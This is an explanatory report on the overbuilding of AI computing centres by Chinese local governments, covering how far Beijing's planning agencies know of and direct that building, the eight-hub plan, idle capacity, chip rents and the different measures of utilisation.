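# Local Overbuilding of AI Data Centres in China and What It Shows About Central Control

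## Who plans, pays for and runs China's AI data centres

AI computing centres are data centres built around the chips that train and run artificial-intelligence models. From 2023 on, Chinese provinces, cities and counties built hundreds of them, and many then stood largely idle. The central government in Beijing tried to limit new projects, count existing centres and find users for the surplus, but local building continued into 2026. How much of this Beijing controlled also matters outside China, because Beijing could keep a promise to cap AI computing at home only if it could find the computing power already in the country and stop more from being built.

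Most of China's computing centres were started by a local government or a company. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, argues that governments like China's allocate resources centrally and can override the market. Its Chinese examples are the canals that carry southern water to the dry north and the power lines that carry western electricity to the coast. The examples fit the argument because the central government ordered both schemes and paid for them itself or through state firms, but Kalra and colleagues chose cases with a visible link to national strategy.

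### Centres, chips and racks

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms and licenses data centres, sets the official classification. Its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) distinguishes general data centres, AI computing centres and supercomputing centres. A general data centre runs mostly on ordinary processors (CPUs) and handles websites, storage and company software. An AI computing centre (*zhisuan zhongxin*, "intelligent computing centre") adds large numbers of graphics processors (GPUs) or other specialised chips. Supercomputing centres mainly serve science and the state. An official glossary, *名词解释* (2024), lists aerospace, defence, oil exploration, climate modelling and genome sequencing among their uses.

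Computing capacity is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOPS. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second, and one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. Chinese officials give AI totals at 16-bit precision (FP16). At that precision, one Nvidia H100, an American chip commonly used as a yardstick, provides roughly 1 PFLOPS, so 1 EFLOPS is about 1,000 H100s. Chips do 16-bit arithmetic faster than 32-bit or 64-bit, so the same data centre has a higher total at FP16. MIIT equated 1 EFLOPS with 500,000 server CPUs or five Tianhe-2A supercomputers without specifying the precision.

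Ren Tao, deputy head of the data bureau in Zhongwei, a city in the north-western region of Ningxia, told the news site 环球网 that the city had 186,000 AI chips with a capacity of 130,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025. On paper, that equals about 130,000 H100s, or 0.7 of an H100 per chip.

A data centre's use can be measured by its racking rate, the share of rack space with equipment installed, or by its utilisation, the share of installed computing capacity doing work. Officials do not always distinguish the two. The city of Beijing's 2022 glossary, also titled *名词解释*, gives "data-centre utilisation rate" as another name for the racking rate. But a centre can have full racks and idle chips, and even busy chips run well below their rated speed. CAICT, the research institute attached to MIIT, studied how AI computing centres serve their users in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), which treats 40–50% of the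 theoretical maximum as a good result for a cluster training a model.

What a centre can be used for depends on its size. CAICT estimates that training a large general model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while a centre of about 100 PFLOPS is enough to adapt a smaller model to one industry or to run an already trained model.

### The agencies, the local governments and the builders

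The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, sets Beijing's preferred locations for data centres. In 2022 the NDRC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and two other bodies approved eight national data-centre hubs. The NDRC also writes the rules on how much energy new projects may use. MIIT sets technical targets, keeps the register of computing centres and issues licences. The National Data Administration (NDA), set up in 2023 under the NDRC, runs data and computing-network policy. Their duties overlap. Under the July 2024 plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, the NDRC, MIIT, the NDA and the energy administration share responsibility for where data centres go "according to their duties", with no lead agency.

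Provinces and cities then write their own plans, which can be very large. Under MIIT's 2023 plan, the whole country would have 50 AI computing centres by 2025 and about 105 EFLOPS of AI computing (35% of a total of 300). In June 2026 Chongqing, a province-level municipality, set a target of 100 EFLOPS by 2027 in 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), its plan for becoming a computing hub. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because they may use different precisions and Chongqing counts all the capacity it can schedule, probably including machines in Xinjiang. Cities also make their own building rules, such as Shanghai's requirements for the siting, scale, assessment and monitoring of AI computing centres in 上海市经济信息化委's *关于印发《上海市智算中心建设导则（2025年版）》的通知* (2025).

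Local governments often build centres through local investment platforms, which are companies they own that borrow and build on their behalf. *算力风暴* (文 and 王, 2025), by two analysts at the credit-rating firm Dagong, describes one case in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen. The district's platform set up a computing subsidiary in August 2024. Seven months later the subsidiary switched on its first cluster of 2,000 PFLOPS, which cost about 488 million yuan, or 244,000 yuan per PFLOPS. Two more phases were planned to bring total capacity to 10,000 PFLOPS and total cost to 2.2 billion yuan. In Jinan, a provincial capital, the city's platform built a centre of 1,000 PFLOPS in 2023.

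文 and 王 conclude that such platforms tie computing power to local needs and so avoid blind expansion. Their evidence is three company profiles drawn from public material. In the same month, CAICT found that use varied widely between centres and that those led by local governments and state platforms had the most room to improve. CAICT's judgement deserves more weight because it had more reason to flatter local governments than to embarrass them.

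The three state telecoms companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, build on a larger scale. China Mobile's centre in Harbin alone has 6.93 EFLOPS. The central government owns all three companies, so it can instruct them as a shareholder, which it cannot do with a district platform in Shenzhen. The large technology firms, including Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, build for their own models and rent out capacity through their cloud services. The owner and operator of a centre are sometimes different. For example, Baidu and the carmaker Changan jointly built a 1.42 EFLOPS centre, which Changan uses for self-driving research.

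### How a project gets through

The builder of an AI computing centre deals with several agencies in turn between proposal and opening, and most of them are local.

A data-centre project usually starts at the development and reform bureau of the city, county or district, a counterpart of the NDRC that works for the local government. Even a big project inside a national hub can start there. In March 2026, for example, the bureau of Qujiang, a district of Shaoguan in Guangdong, approved a 1.85 billion yuan data-centre project, according to Blackridge Research's *China’s Data Center Industry*.

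The energy review comes next and is, on paper, the strongest check. The NDRC's current rules, Order 31, took effect on 1 September 2025 and bar builders from starting work on a project that has not passed, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). Shaanxi province's version, 陕西省发展和改革委员会's *陕西省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025), also forbids anyone to operate a finished facility that skipped the review. For a project that only buys equipment, work starts when the machines have arrived and installation begins, so putting chips into an existing hall seems to count as starting work.

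Under Zhejiang province's draft rules for Order 31, *浙江省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法（征求意见稿）*, who reviews a project depends on thresholds of annual energy use, measured in tonnes of coal equivalent. The table converts those thresholds into electrical power and then into numbers of H100s. The second conversion uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, based on one Huawei site. *AI data centers updates*, a running dataset from the American research group Epoch AI, lists that site at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

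| Annual energy use (tonnes of coal equivalent) | Constant power draw | Equivalent in H100s | Reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 1–5 MW | 400–2,200 | County or district |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 5–9 MW | 2,200–4,400 | City |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 9–46 MW | 4,400–22,000 | City, on the province's behalf |
| 50,000 and above | 46 MW and above | 22,000 and above | Province |
| 500,000 and above, in "key sectors" | about 190 MW and above | about 90,000 and above | NDRC |

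(The first four rows count a kilowatt-hour as 0.1229 kg of coal, its heat value. The last counts it as about 0.3 kg, roughly what a power station burns to produce it, because the draft uses the higher of the two there.)

These are rough conversions from one province's draft. A centre like Longgang's first phase would draw about 4 megawatts, and in Zhejiang the county would review it. Even all 10,000 PFLOPS together would need review only by the city. The NDRC would review only the very largest sites, and only if data centres belong to the "key sectors", which the draft leaves national rules to define. Under the previous rules, *固定资产投资项目节能审查办法*, the NDRC wrote the procedure and supervised how localities reviewed large energy-intensive projects.

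Data centres are funded by a mix of the owner's capital, loans, bonds and often local subsidies. In most of the country, one of two grid companies owned by the central government provides the electricity connection, so Beijing could in theory stop a project by refusing to connect it. It has mainly used electricity policy to influence what kind of power data centres use. *推动算力电力协同 提升数据中心绿电使用比例* (齐, 2025) reports that central agencies wanted new data centres in the hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources.

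MIIT gets involved late, when a company applies for the telecoms licence it needs to sell data-centre or cloud services. The applicant must already be a registered company. *Navigating Regulatory Regime of Data Centres in China (I)*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, puts the review at up to 60 days. A firm that builds a data centre purely for its own use doesn't sell these services, so this requirement doesn't apply to it.

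MIIT's register covers much smaller centres. For the 2024 count, MIIT ordered an entry for every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each. That threshold is 250 kilowatts in total, enough for about 120 H100s. The companies fill in the entries themselves. 上海市经济信息化委's *关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), dated 6 January, passed the order on to firms in Shanghai and gave them until 13 January. There is some on-site checking. Under 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), the city inspects the energy use of computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, again on MIIT's instructions. Both the register and the inspections deal with centres that already exist.

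Once a centre is open, the operator rents out its computing power. CAICT found that operators usually price large training jobs by the server-month and charge for adapting and running models by the card-hour, meaning one AI chip for one hour. Longgang's subsidiary planned to build to order for big customers and to offer smaller ones long contracts or pay-as-you-go pricing. The operator knows how many card-hours went unsold, but the central government has to ask for that figure.

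Some of this may be changing. In July 2026 *Keeping up with the provinces* (2026), a weekly briefing from the consultancy Trivium China, reported rumours that the NDRC and MIIT had circulated new guidance. The guidance would bar local governments from building data centres below 300 million yuan, 1,000 racks and 2,500 kilowatts. Larger projects would need approval in advance, and the largest could be built only in designated areas under central oversight. If the rumours are right, a project like Longgang's first phase would be big enough to go ahead but would need approval first.

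### Central knowledge and central direction

"Control" can mean two things here. *Central knowledge* is how accurately Beijing knows how much computing power exists, where it is, which chips it uses and how much of it is being used. *Central direction* is how far Beijing's orders change what gets built, where, with which chips and for what purpose.

A published national total is weak evidence that the central government knows what is happening locally, because the operators supplied the numbers. The evidence is stronger if central agencies' figures agree with one another and with outside estimates, if officials can identify particular idle centres, and if they hear of projects before they open. Totals that change sharply with each new count would suggest that the government doesn't know, as would officials learning about empty centres from newspapers.

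Central direction is harder to judge, because a builder that follows Beijing's order may have planned to do the same thing anyway. The informative cases are those where someone obeyed an order against their own preference, such as a county that dropped a project it wanted or a company that bought a chip it thought worse. Even then, a shortage of chips or customers can produce the same drop in building as an obeyed ban, so it helps to compare places under the order with places outside it and to check when building fell. Evidence against central direction includes builders splitting projects to stay under a threshold, renaming them, collecting exemptions, or continuing to build where Beijing had said to stop.

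Beijing can be well informed about local data centres without directing them. CAICT wrote in 2025 that local state-led centres were doing poorly, so people close to MIIT evidently knew of the problem, at least in outline. Beijing may tolerate the waste because much of the loss falls on local budgets and capacity that is idle this year may find users next year. China Telecom, according to CAICT, deliberately builds somewhat ahead of demand. From outside, such tolerance is hard to distinguish from an inability to act until Beijing gives an order and the results can be seen.

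Beijing can also issue orders without the information needed to enforce them. Sometimes this does no harm, since customs officers can hold back a shipment of chips without knowing which centre ordered it. But under the July 2024 plan, cities whose data centres have an overall racking rate below 50% should not, "in principle", plan new large ones. To apply that rule, Beijing needs every city to report its racking rate honestly, including cities that want to build. Even with honest reports, a city whose racks are full of idle chips would pass.

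## The 2022 plan to concentrate data centres in eight hubs

In February 2022, the NDRC and other agencies approved eight data-centre hubs under a plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" (*dongshu xisuan*). The central government's website, gov.cn, presented the plan as a successor to the state's cross-country water, gas and electricity schemes. Data centres differ from those schemes because any county with land and a loan can build one, whereas only the state can build a canal across China. Because the plan sets locations and numerical targets with deadlines, it is a fairly direct test of whether Beijing decides where computing power goes.

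### The hubs and the case for going west

Most customers for computing power are in the east, where land and electricity are expensive. The west has cheap wind and solar power, cooler air and empty land. The NDRC meant to send the western hubs back-office processing, offline analysis, storage and backup, none of which needs an instant response (张静, 2026, *陕西拿下“算力新牌照”*).

Beijing also worried about waste from the beginning. Its 2021 implementation plan for the hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, called for orderly building and warned against everyone rushing in at once. In *“东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*, 杨 and 何 (2022) report that Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Center, said filling half-empty data centres in central and western China was one of the project's starting points.

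*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) maps the eight hubs and the ten clusters inside them. The last column of the table lists the strengths that the state broadcaster highlighted in *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (CCTV News, 2026).

| Hub | Clusters | Strength, according to CCTV News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Close to Beijing, with a one-way network delay under 2 milliseconds |
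| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Wuhu sells several kinds of computing from a catalogue |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Processes data from Hong Kong and Macao and sends it back |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Sends Chongqing's data to Xinjiang to train models |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | More than 85% renewable electricity |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Hydropower, and caves for cooling |
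| Gansu | Qingyang | Trains large models on Chinese chips |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Dry, cool desert air |

Large industrial users pay 0.6–0.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Zhejiang, on the coast, and 0.3–0.4 yuan in Xinjiang, in the far west, according to *新疆算力布局优势显现* (中国网, 2026). A centre of 10,000 PFLOPS running all year would save roughly 55 million yuan by moving from Zhejiang to Xinjiang, assuming it uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, as Huawei's site does. Longgang planned to spend 2.2 billion yuan on a centre of that size, so the annual saving would be about 2.5% of the building cost.

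Customers also have to pay for the connection. Hanso puts the rent for a one-gigabit-per-second private line at about 160,000 yuan a month, or 1.9 million a year. On the same rough numbers, a customer would have to rent the equivalent of about 350 H100s for the savings on electricity to cover one such line. Moving west makes sense for a company that trains large models, but much less sense for a small firm.

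### The hubs' share of new capacity

Under the July 2024 plan for greener data centres, the hub regions were to have more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. Officials have since given the hubs' share of total capacity instead, but it is possible to work out a minimum for their share of new capacity.

Zhang Xueliang, an economist at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, wrote in *Economic Daily*'s *加快构建全国一体化算力网* (2026) that the hubs had over 80% of AI computing. The national total was 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026, which the NDRC described as 2.5 times the total a year earlier, according to 中国网's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). About 1,130 EFLOPS was therefore new. Even if all the older 750 EFLOPS had been in the hubs, they would have needed about 750 more to reach 80%, which is two-thirds of the new capacity. If the official figures are right,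 the hubs' share of new AI computing passed the 60% mark, at least in the year to March 2026.

This is weak evidence of central direction, because the target was easy to meet. If whole provinces count, the hub regions cover 14 of the 31 provincial-level units in mainland China, including Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Guangdong. A technology company that built near its own offices would often have helped meet the target, even if it knew nothing about the plan. The share of new capacity in the ten clusters alone would be a better test.

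Qingyang, a small city in eastern Gansu, is better evidence. After Beijing named it as a cluster, data-centre companies came to look at sites, and builders started seven projects worth 1.98 billion yuan in the first half of 2022, according to 杨 and 何. Hanso puts Qingyang's computing capacity at 50 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, but doesn't state the numerical precision.

Gansu's rules of August 2022, *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施*, also directed new large data centres, in principle, to Qingyang until the end of 2025. They barred cities and counties from offering cheap land or tax breaks to new centres anywhere else. Much of Gansu has cheap power and a cool climate, so Qingyang's designation probably explains why it got the centres and other cities didn't. But Qingyang wanted the centres, and the rules would be stronger evidence of Beijing's power if another Gansu city had given up a project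 because of them.

Beijing's electricity rules also favour the west. Simeng Deng, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, argued in The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) that provinces like Guizhou and Inner Mongolia suit operators that must meet Beijing's requirement for 80% renewable power. A company can therefore move west to meet that requirement, regardless of the hub plan.

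### Half-empty data centres and the 50% rule

The July 2024 plan also set a national racking-rate target of at least 60% by the end of 2025. It ruled out, in principle, new clusters and new large data centres in cities where the rate was below 50%, counting only centres that had been in service for more than a year. Gansu had adopted nearly the same rule for new clusters two years earlier.

The rule has a big gap for AI. Under Gansu's rules, a data centre is large if it has at least 3,000 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts, or 7.5 megawatts in total, which is enough for roughly 3,500 H100s. Longgang's first phase, with 2,000 PFLOPS, would fall well below that threshold, so a city whose data centres are half empty could plan several more of that size without breaking the rule.

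The 50% rule also clashed with the hub plan. Under the July 2024 plan, companies were to put new large data centres in the hub clusters first. But Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding, published in May 2025, that racking rates in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters were only 34–41%. If citywide rates were similar, the local governments should have stopped planning new large data centres under the 50% rule.

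Capacity still kept growing. All of Ningxia had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, according to Hanso, and a year later Zhongwei alone reported 130. Qingyang set out to double its capacity during 2025. There is little sign that the rule slowed either city, though this doesn't prove that either broke it. Operators may have put the new chips into empty racks, which is what Beijing wanted, and the rule did not cancel projects that cities had already planned.

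It is unclear whether the country reached 60%. When the NDRC reported on the hubs in June 2026, it gave figures for capacity, cables and network delay but not for racking. Four sources told Reuters that use of the computing power itself was lower in mid-2025, at around 20–30%.

### Can data get there in 20 milliseconds?

Network delay is the time that data takes to travel between a user and a data centre. Hanso traces the target of keeping it under 20 milliseconds to a plan from July 2021. In June 2026 the NDRC's spokesperson, Li Chao, said that by the end of 2025 delay was below 20 milliseconds between the eight hubs and from every province to the hubs. Builders had laid 145 trunk cables around the hubs. But in July 2025 a project manager at a server company had told Reuters that many centres, especially in the remote west, still missed the standard.

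Timing may explain part of the difference, since Li's figure describes the network five months later. Routes used to be poor. Hanso describes data from Qingyang going west to Lanzhou and then south-east to Xi'an before heading for the coast. By May 2026 the delay from Qingyang to Beijing or Shanghai was under 15 milliseconds, according to a local expert in Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026).

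Li was also describing the connections between provinces and hubs, whereas the project manager was talking about individual centres, whose customers have to wait for the local links at each end as well. Many western centres are not in a hub.

It is also unclear whether Li's claim refers to one-way or round-trip delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond. Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, is about 3,200 kilometres from Shaoguan in a straight line, so a signal needs at least 16 milliseconds to get there and 32 for the round trip. If Li's claim covers connections from every province to every hub, it can only be true of one-way delay. CCTV News also gave Zhangjiakou's delay as a one-way figure. A user who measures the round trip will get about twice the official number.

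Even this doesn't fully reconcile the figures. Xinhua reports a delay of about 50 milliseconds between Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, and Chongqing, which is in a hub. If that is a round trip, one way takes about 25 milliseconds, which is still over the limit. Both statements can be true only if the NDRC's covers less than it seems to. Li may have meant each province's nearest hub, or the best dedicated lines rather than ordinary connections.

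A delay of a few milliseconds matters little for training a model, because the job runs for weeks. Delay does matter for services such as online games and shopping, which Xinhua lists as work that has to stay in the east.

### Xinjiang builds anyway

Xinjiang was not one of the eight hubs. Yet when Reuters reviewed government procurement documents in July 2025, it found 12.4 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres so far that year, most of it in Xinjiang. The national total was 24.7 billion yuan for all of 2024 and 2.4 billion for 2023.

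Xinjiang could build a great deal without breaking any clear ban from Beijing. The July 2024 plan called for the hub layout to be a "rigid constraint", but large new centres only had to go to the hub clusters "preferentially". The plan also left room for data centres that serve their own province.

Beijing knew about at least some of this construction. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs its own cities and farms in the region, had 37 data centres in 2025 and was building ten more. Hanso took these figures from an article that the National Data Administration posted on its website in June 2025. The article presented the centres as a contribution to Eastern Data, Western Computing. One of the Corps' projects, in a city 50 kilometres from Kazakhstan, was to cost 2.3 billion yuan and provide 5,000 PFLOPS.

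中国网 put Xinjiang's installed AI capacity at 18,500 PFLOPS in June 2026, only about 1% of the national total. Reuters counted government procurement, which leaves out much of what private technology companies buy, and some of the centres from 2025 may not have opened yet. Xinjiang's lead in the procurement figures shows that state money was going outside the hubs, but most of China's computing power was inside them.

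Some of the demand for Xinjiang's computing power comes from Chongqing, which is in one of the hubs. *算电协同（上）* (杨 and 张, 2026) reports that a company in Yiwu County, Hami, supplied 2,000 PFLOPS to the Chongqing carmaker Changan to train its self-driving models, under a scheme called "Xinjiang computing into Chongqing". Chongqing's June 2026 plan also encourages companies to help build a "Chongqing (Xinjiang)" computing base with clusters of more than 10,000 chips. If Chongqing counts those machines towards its own total, the hubs' reported computing power will include machines about 2,000 kilometres outside them.

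### Three new areas on the map

By June 2026 the NDRC was describing the national layout as "8+10+3": eight hubs, ten clusters and three areas for "computing and power coordination". This coordination means planning data centres together with their electricity supply, usually wind and solar. Li did not name the three areas.

Two of the three areas in the new category are probably Xinjiang and Qinghai. *算电协同助力算力网建设* (田 and 刘, 2026) lists the places where Beijing had tried out this kind of coordination as the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, Yangtze River Delta and Inner Mongolia hubs, and regions rich in clean energy such as Qinghai and Xinjiang. The "3" could instead be the three hubs on that list, but they are already among the eight, so the new category would add no new places. The *Xinjiang Daily* article *算力起势* (石鑫, 2026) describes Xinjiang as a pilot province for coordination with the same policies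 as the eight hubs. If Xinjiang and Qinghai are both included, the third area remains unknown.

Beijing seems to have approved Xinjiang's data centres after the fact. The region was not on the 2022 map, led state procurement in early 2025, and had the hubs' privileges by June 2026. Some of the construction may have followed Beijing's encouragement, because 石鑫 credits the pilot status with helping to get some of the existing centres built but does not say when it was granted. However, the Corps' 37 centres existed by mid-2025, a year before the NDRC's new layout.

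In Qinghai, by contrast, most of the capacity came from a centrally owned company. A single China Unicom site there has 17,000 PFLOPS, more than 70% of the province's computing power, according to 新华网's *绿电赋能国产算力* (2026). Centrally owned firms were also moving into Xinjiang. In the first quarter of 2026, eighteen of them signed agreements there for 92 projects in computing and other fields, worth about 170 billion yuan. In May China Unicom began a 16,000 PFLOPS project in Changji, near Urumqi. Xinjiang's target for the end of the year is 60,000 PFLOPS, more than three times what it had in June.

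Beijing may have changed its mind about where it wanted data centres. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds that the energy plan for 2026–2030 treats computing as a source of electricity demand that can absorb surplus wind and solar power. Xinjiang and Qinghai have plenty of this surplus. If so, Xinjiang built early what Beijing later decided it wanted, and neither side had to give in. The record could also mean that Beijing found it easier to add Xinjiang to the map than to stop it from building.

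The ministries also differ in which places they designate. In August 2026 MIIT named 17 provinces and cities as regional nodes for connecting and scheduling computing power, as 张静 reports. Six of them, including Shaanxi and Hubei, are outside the hub regions, while Xinjiang and Qinghai are not on the list. A local government that did not receive one national designation could therefore still get another.

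## The centres built in 2023 and 2024 and how much of them stood idle

Western data centres were already short of customers when the NDRC approved the hubs, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April 2022, 中国电子报 (2022), an electronics industry newspaper, put their racking rate below 50%, although places like Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had been building large sites for six or seven years. ChatGPT then gave local governments and investors a new reason to build data centres, now equipped with AI chips.

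### From scarce chips to unopened boxes

Local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. Builders had completed about 150 of them by the end of 2024.

Many of these builders were new to the business. MIT Technology Review (2025) interviewed Xiao Li, a former property contractor who became a data-centre project manager in 2023. American export controls covered Nvidia's best chips, so traders smuggled many of them in through Shenzhen. At the peak, an H100 chip could sell for 200,000 yuan on the black market.

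The figure of 500 counts announcements, and an announcement could mean very little. Pan's *Tech war* reports that in May 2024 Jixi, a coal-mining city in the north-east, signed a deal with a Hainan construction company for a 14 billion yuan data centre. That is more than half of the 24.7 billion yuan of state procurement that Reuters counted nationwide that year. Local governments also cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months to July 2025. Still, the state did spend real money, and its procurement rose tenfold between 2023 and 2024.

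The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s then fell from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000 by March 2025, according to TechSpot's account of the MIT Technology Review investigation. That is a drop from about 31 yuan an hour per chip to 13.

The fall in rents made it harder for anyone who had bought late to recover their money. At the peak rent, an H100 bought for 200,000 yuan would have earned back its price in about nine months, ignoring the cost of electricity, staff and the rest of the server. At the new rent, it would have taken 21 months. If the owner could rent it out only 30% of the time, it would have taken nearly six years, longer than many owners can expect to rent out a chip at a good price.

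In January 2025, Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* described AI chips still in unopened boxes, including A100s, an older Nvidia model that had once cost nearly 100,000 yuan. "It seems like everyone is selling, but few are buying," Xiao Li told MIT Technology Review. He knew of two projects that couldn't raise more money and were selling surplus chips.

Some of the fall in Chinese rents might have happened even if every centre had been full, though, because H100s were also getting older. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which covers the worldwide market, reports that until late 2025 most people expected H100 rents to drop a lot as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived.

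### Why the customers didn't come

TechSpot reports that Jimmy Goodrich, a technology adviser to RAND, put much of the blame on inexperienced companies and local governments that had joined the rush. An employee of a Chinese chip start-up told Pan that provincial governments gave little thought to how a centre would operate once built. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that builders expected the government and state firms to be buyers. Subsidies and easy credit also let builders go ahead without a customer.

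In April 2024, Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Center, publicly warned that many places were building centres to suit their suppliers' sales plans and might create a glut. The State Information Center belongs to the NDRC, China's central planning agency, so at least one of the agency's own experts knew of the problem in outline while local governments were still signing contracts. State procurement still reached a record that year.

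Centres stood idle partly because investors had built them for training. A company that trains a large model wants whole servers for weeks or months, with very fast links between the chips. Demand for inference, running a finished model to answer users, comes in bursts at all hours. Inference customers want to pay for what they use, by the card-hour or by the token (a fragment of text that models read and write). Someone also has to supply the software that spreads their requests across the chips. In *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), CAICT writes that the old business of renting out racks and bare servers no longer suits AI developers.

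Training clusters can also do inference, and CAICT's 2025 study found that operators often choose training chips for it because they have more memory. But many local centres, with a thousand chips or so, were too small to train a large general model and had no inference service to sell. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, told Pan that the idle government-backed centres tended to be far from the largest cities or too small for mainstream demand.

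DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025, often gets the blame for the reversal. Sixth Tone, for example, writes of a boom "just before the arrival of DeepSeek" that left investors stranded. The blame is partly justified, because DeepSeek gave away a strong model, so many firms that might have trained their own could adapt or use an existing one.

But centres were idle before DeepSeek released R1, so it doesn't fit as the original cause. Pan reported idle centres in October 2024, and Wallstreetcn's article, published within days of the release, describes weak demand throughout 2024. DeepSeek probably removed the hope that training customers would eventually appear, but it also brought some centres new business. A county-level centre in Lichuan, Hubei, installed DeepSeek's models in February 2025, and CAICT reports that its "fill rate" passed 80% within three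 months of launch.

Many centres had a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips, which made the surplus harder to rent out. Government-backed projects were often under pressure to prefer the Chinese ones. A customer whose software runs on Nvidia's CUDA, the standard set of programming tools, has to rewrite and test it for each additional kind of chip, and a discount may not cover the cost of the engineers' time. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Pan that Chinese chips worked only with certain models, so anyone who wanted to train or use foreign models had to find Nvidia cards elsewhere.

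Poor connections between chips have a similar effect. An essay by the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (2026), *中国算力过剩是个伪命题*, argues that a badly connected cluster of 1,000 chips can get less done than a well-tuned one of 200. A local government that measures capacity by counting chips would report the first cluster as five times larger.

Distance seems to be a weaker explanation. EMARKETER and others say that remote sites were too far away for inference, which has to be fast. CAICT's study gives the usual limits as about 50 milliseconds for chat, 100 for a talking robot and 200 for generating images. Qingyang's connections to Beijing and Shanghai were well within those limits by May 2026, so most of these services could run there. In 2024, connections were slower and more expensive. 中国证券报 (2026) reports that renting a high-speed link could once cost over a million yuan a year and now costs 200,000–300,000.

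Gansu Yisuan, which runs a cluster of about 10,000 chips in Qingyang, did find customers. It told 环球网 that use had been close to 80% since the cluster opened in 2024. The cluster provides 2,500 PFLOPS, so each chip has only about a quarter of the power of an H100. But Yisuan had signed up Meitu, whose photo apps use the chips to generate images. That work suits modest chips in a remote city because a few seconds' wait for a picture hardly matters.

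### Five measures of use

Reports of idle centres use the word "utilisation" for several different things. 观察者网 lists five measures that the industry uses.

| Measure | What it tells you | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racking rate | How much of the rack space has equipment in it | Machines that nobody has switched on |
| Powered-on time | How much of the time the installed machines are running | Chips that are on but have no work |
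| Chip load | How heavily the running chips are working | Work lost to crashes and restarts |
| Effective training throughput | How much useful training the chips get through, after delays and failures | Chips doing work other than training |
| Paid use | How much of the capacity brings in orders and cash | Customers who rent chips and leave them idle |

Averaging these percentages would make no sense, because each is a share of something different. In an imaginary centre, half the racks hold equipment, the machines are on 90% of the time, the chips have work for 60% of that time, and while working they reach 40% of their rated speed. The four numbers average 60%, but the centre delivers only 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 11%, of the computing it could deliver if its racks were full and its chips always ran at their rated speed.

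Paid use can't be included in that multiplication, because payment and actual use can differ. A company may rent a hundred servers for a year and use them for only three months, so the owner is paid for the full year while the chips are mostly idle. A city may also give computing time to a university, which keeps the chips busy but earns nothing.

Whether 40% is a bad result therefore depends on the measure. A racking rate of 40% means that more than half the building is empty, but a training cluster that reaches 40% of its theoretical maximum speed is doing well by CAICT's standard.

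Journalists also confuse these measures. Sixth Tone writes that the NDRC wanted at least 60% of the country's data centres online by the end of 2025, but this is almost certainly the racking-rate target from the July 2024 plan. That target concerns how much space is filled with machines, so China could meet it with every centre online and 40% of the space empty, or with every installed machine switched off.

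### Where the idleness figures come from

The best-known figure is that up to 80% of China's new computing power stood unused. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) shows that it came from Chinese news outlets, which MIT Technology Review quoted in March 2025. EMARKETER then attributed it to MIT Technology Review. By mid-2026, a version from the JPMorgan report *Beyond the Benchmarks* was circulating in China. That report cites an estimate that up to 80% of the country's data centres might be idle.

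If this is the same estimate, it became broader as it was repeated. The March 2025 version covered newly built computing power and gave an upper limit ("up to"). The later one covers all data centres, including ordinary ones that host websites and busy ones that belong to Alibaba or China Mobile. 观察者网 rightly objects to it on these grounds.

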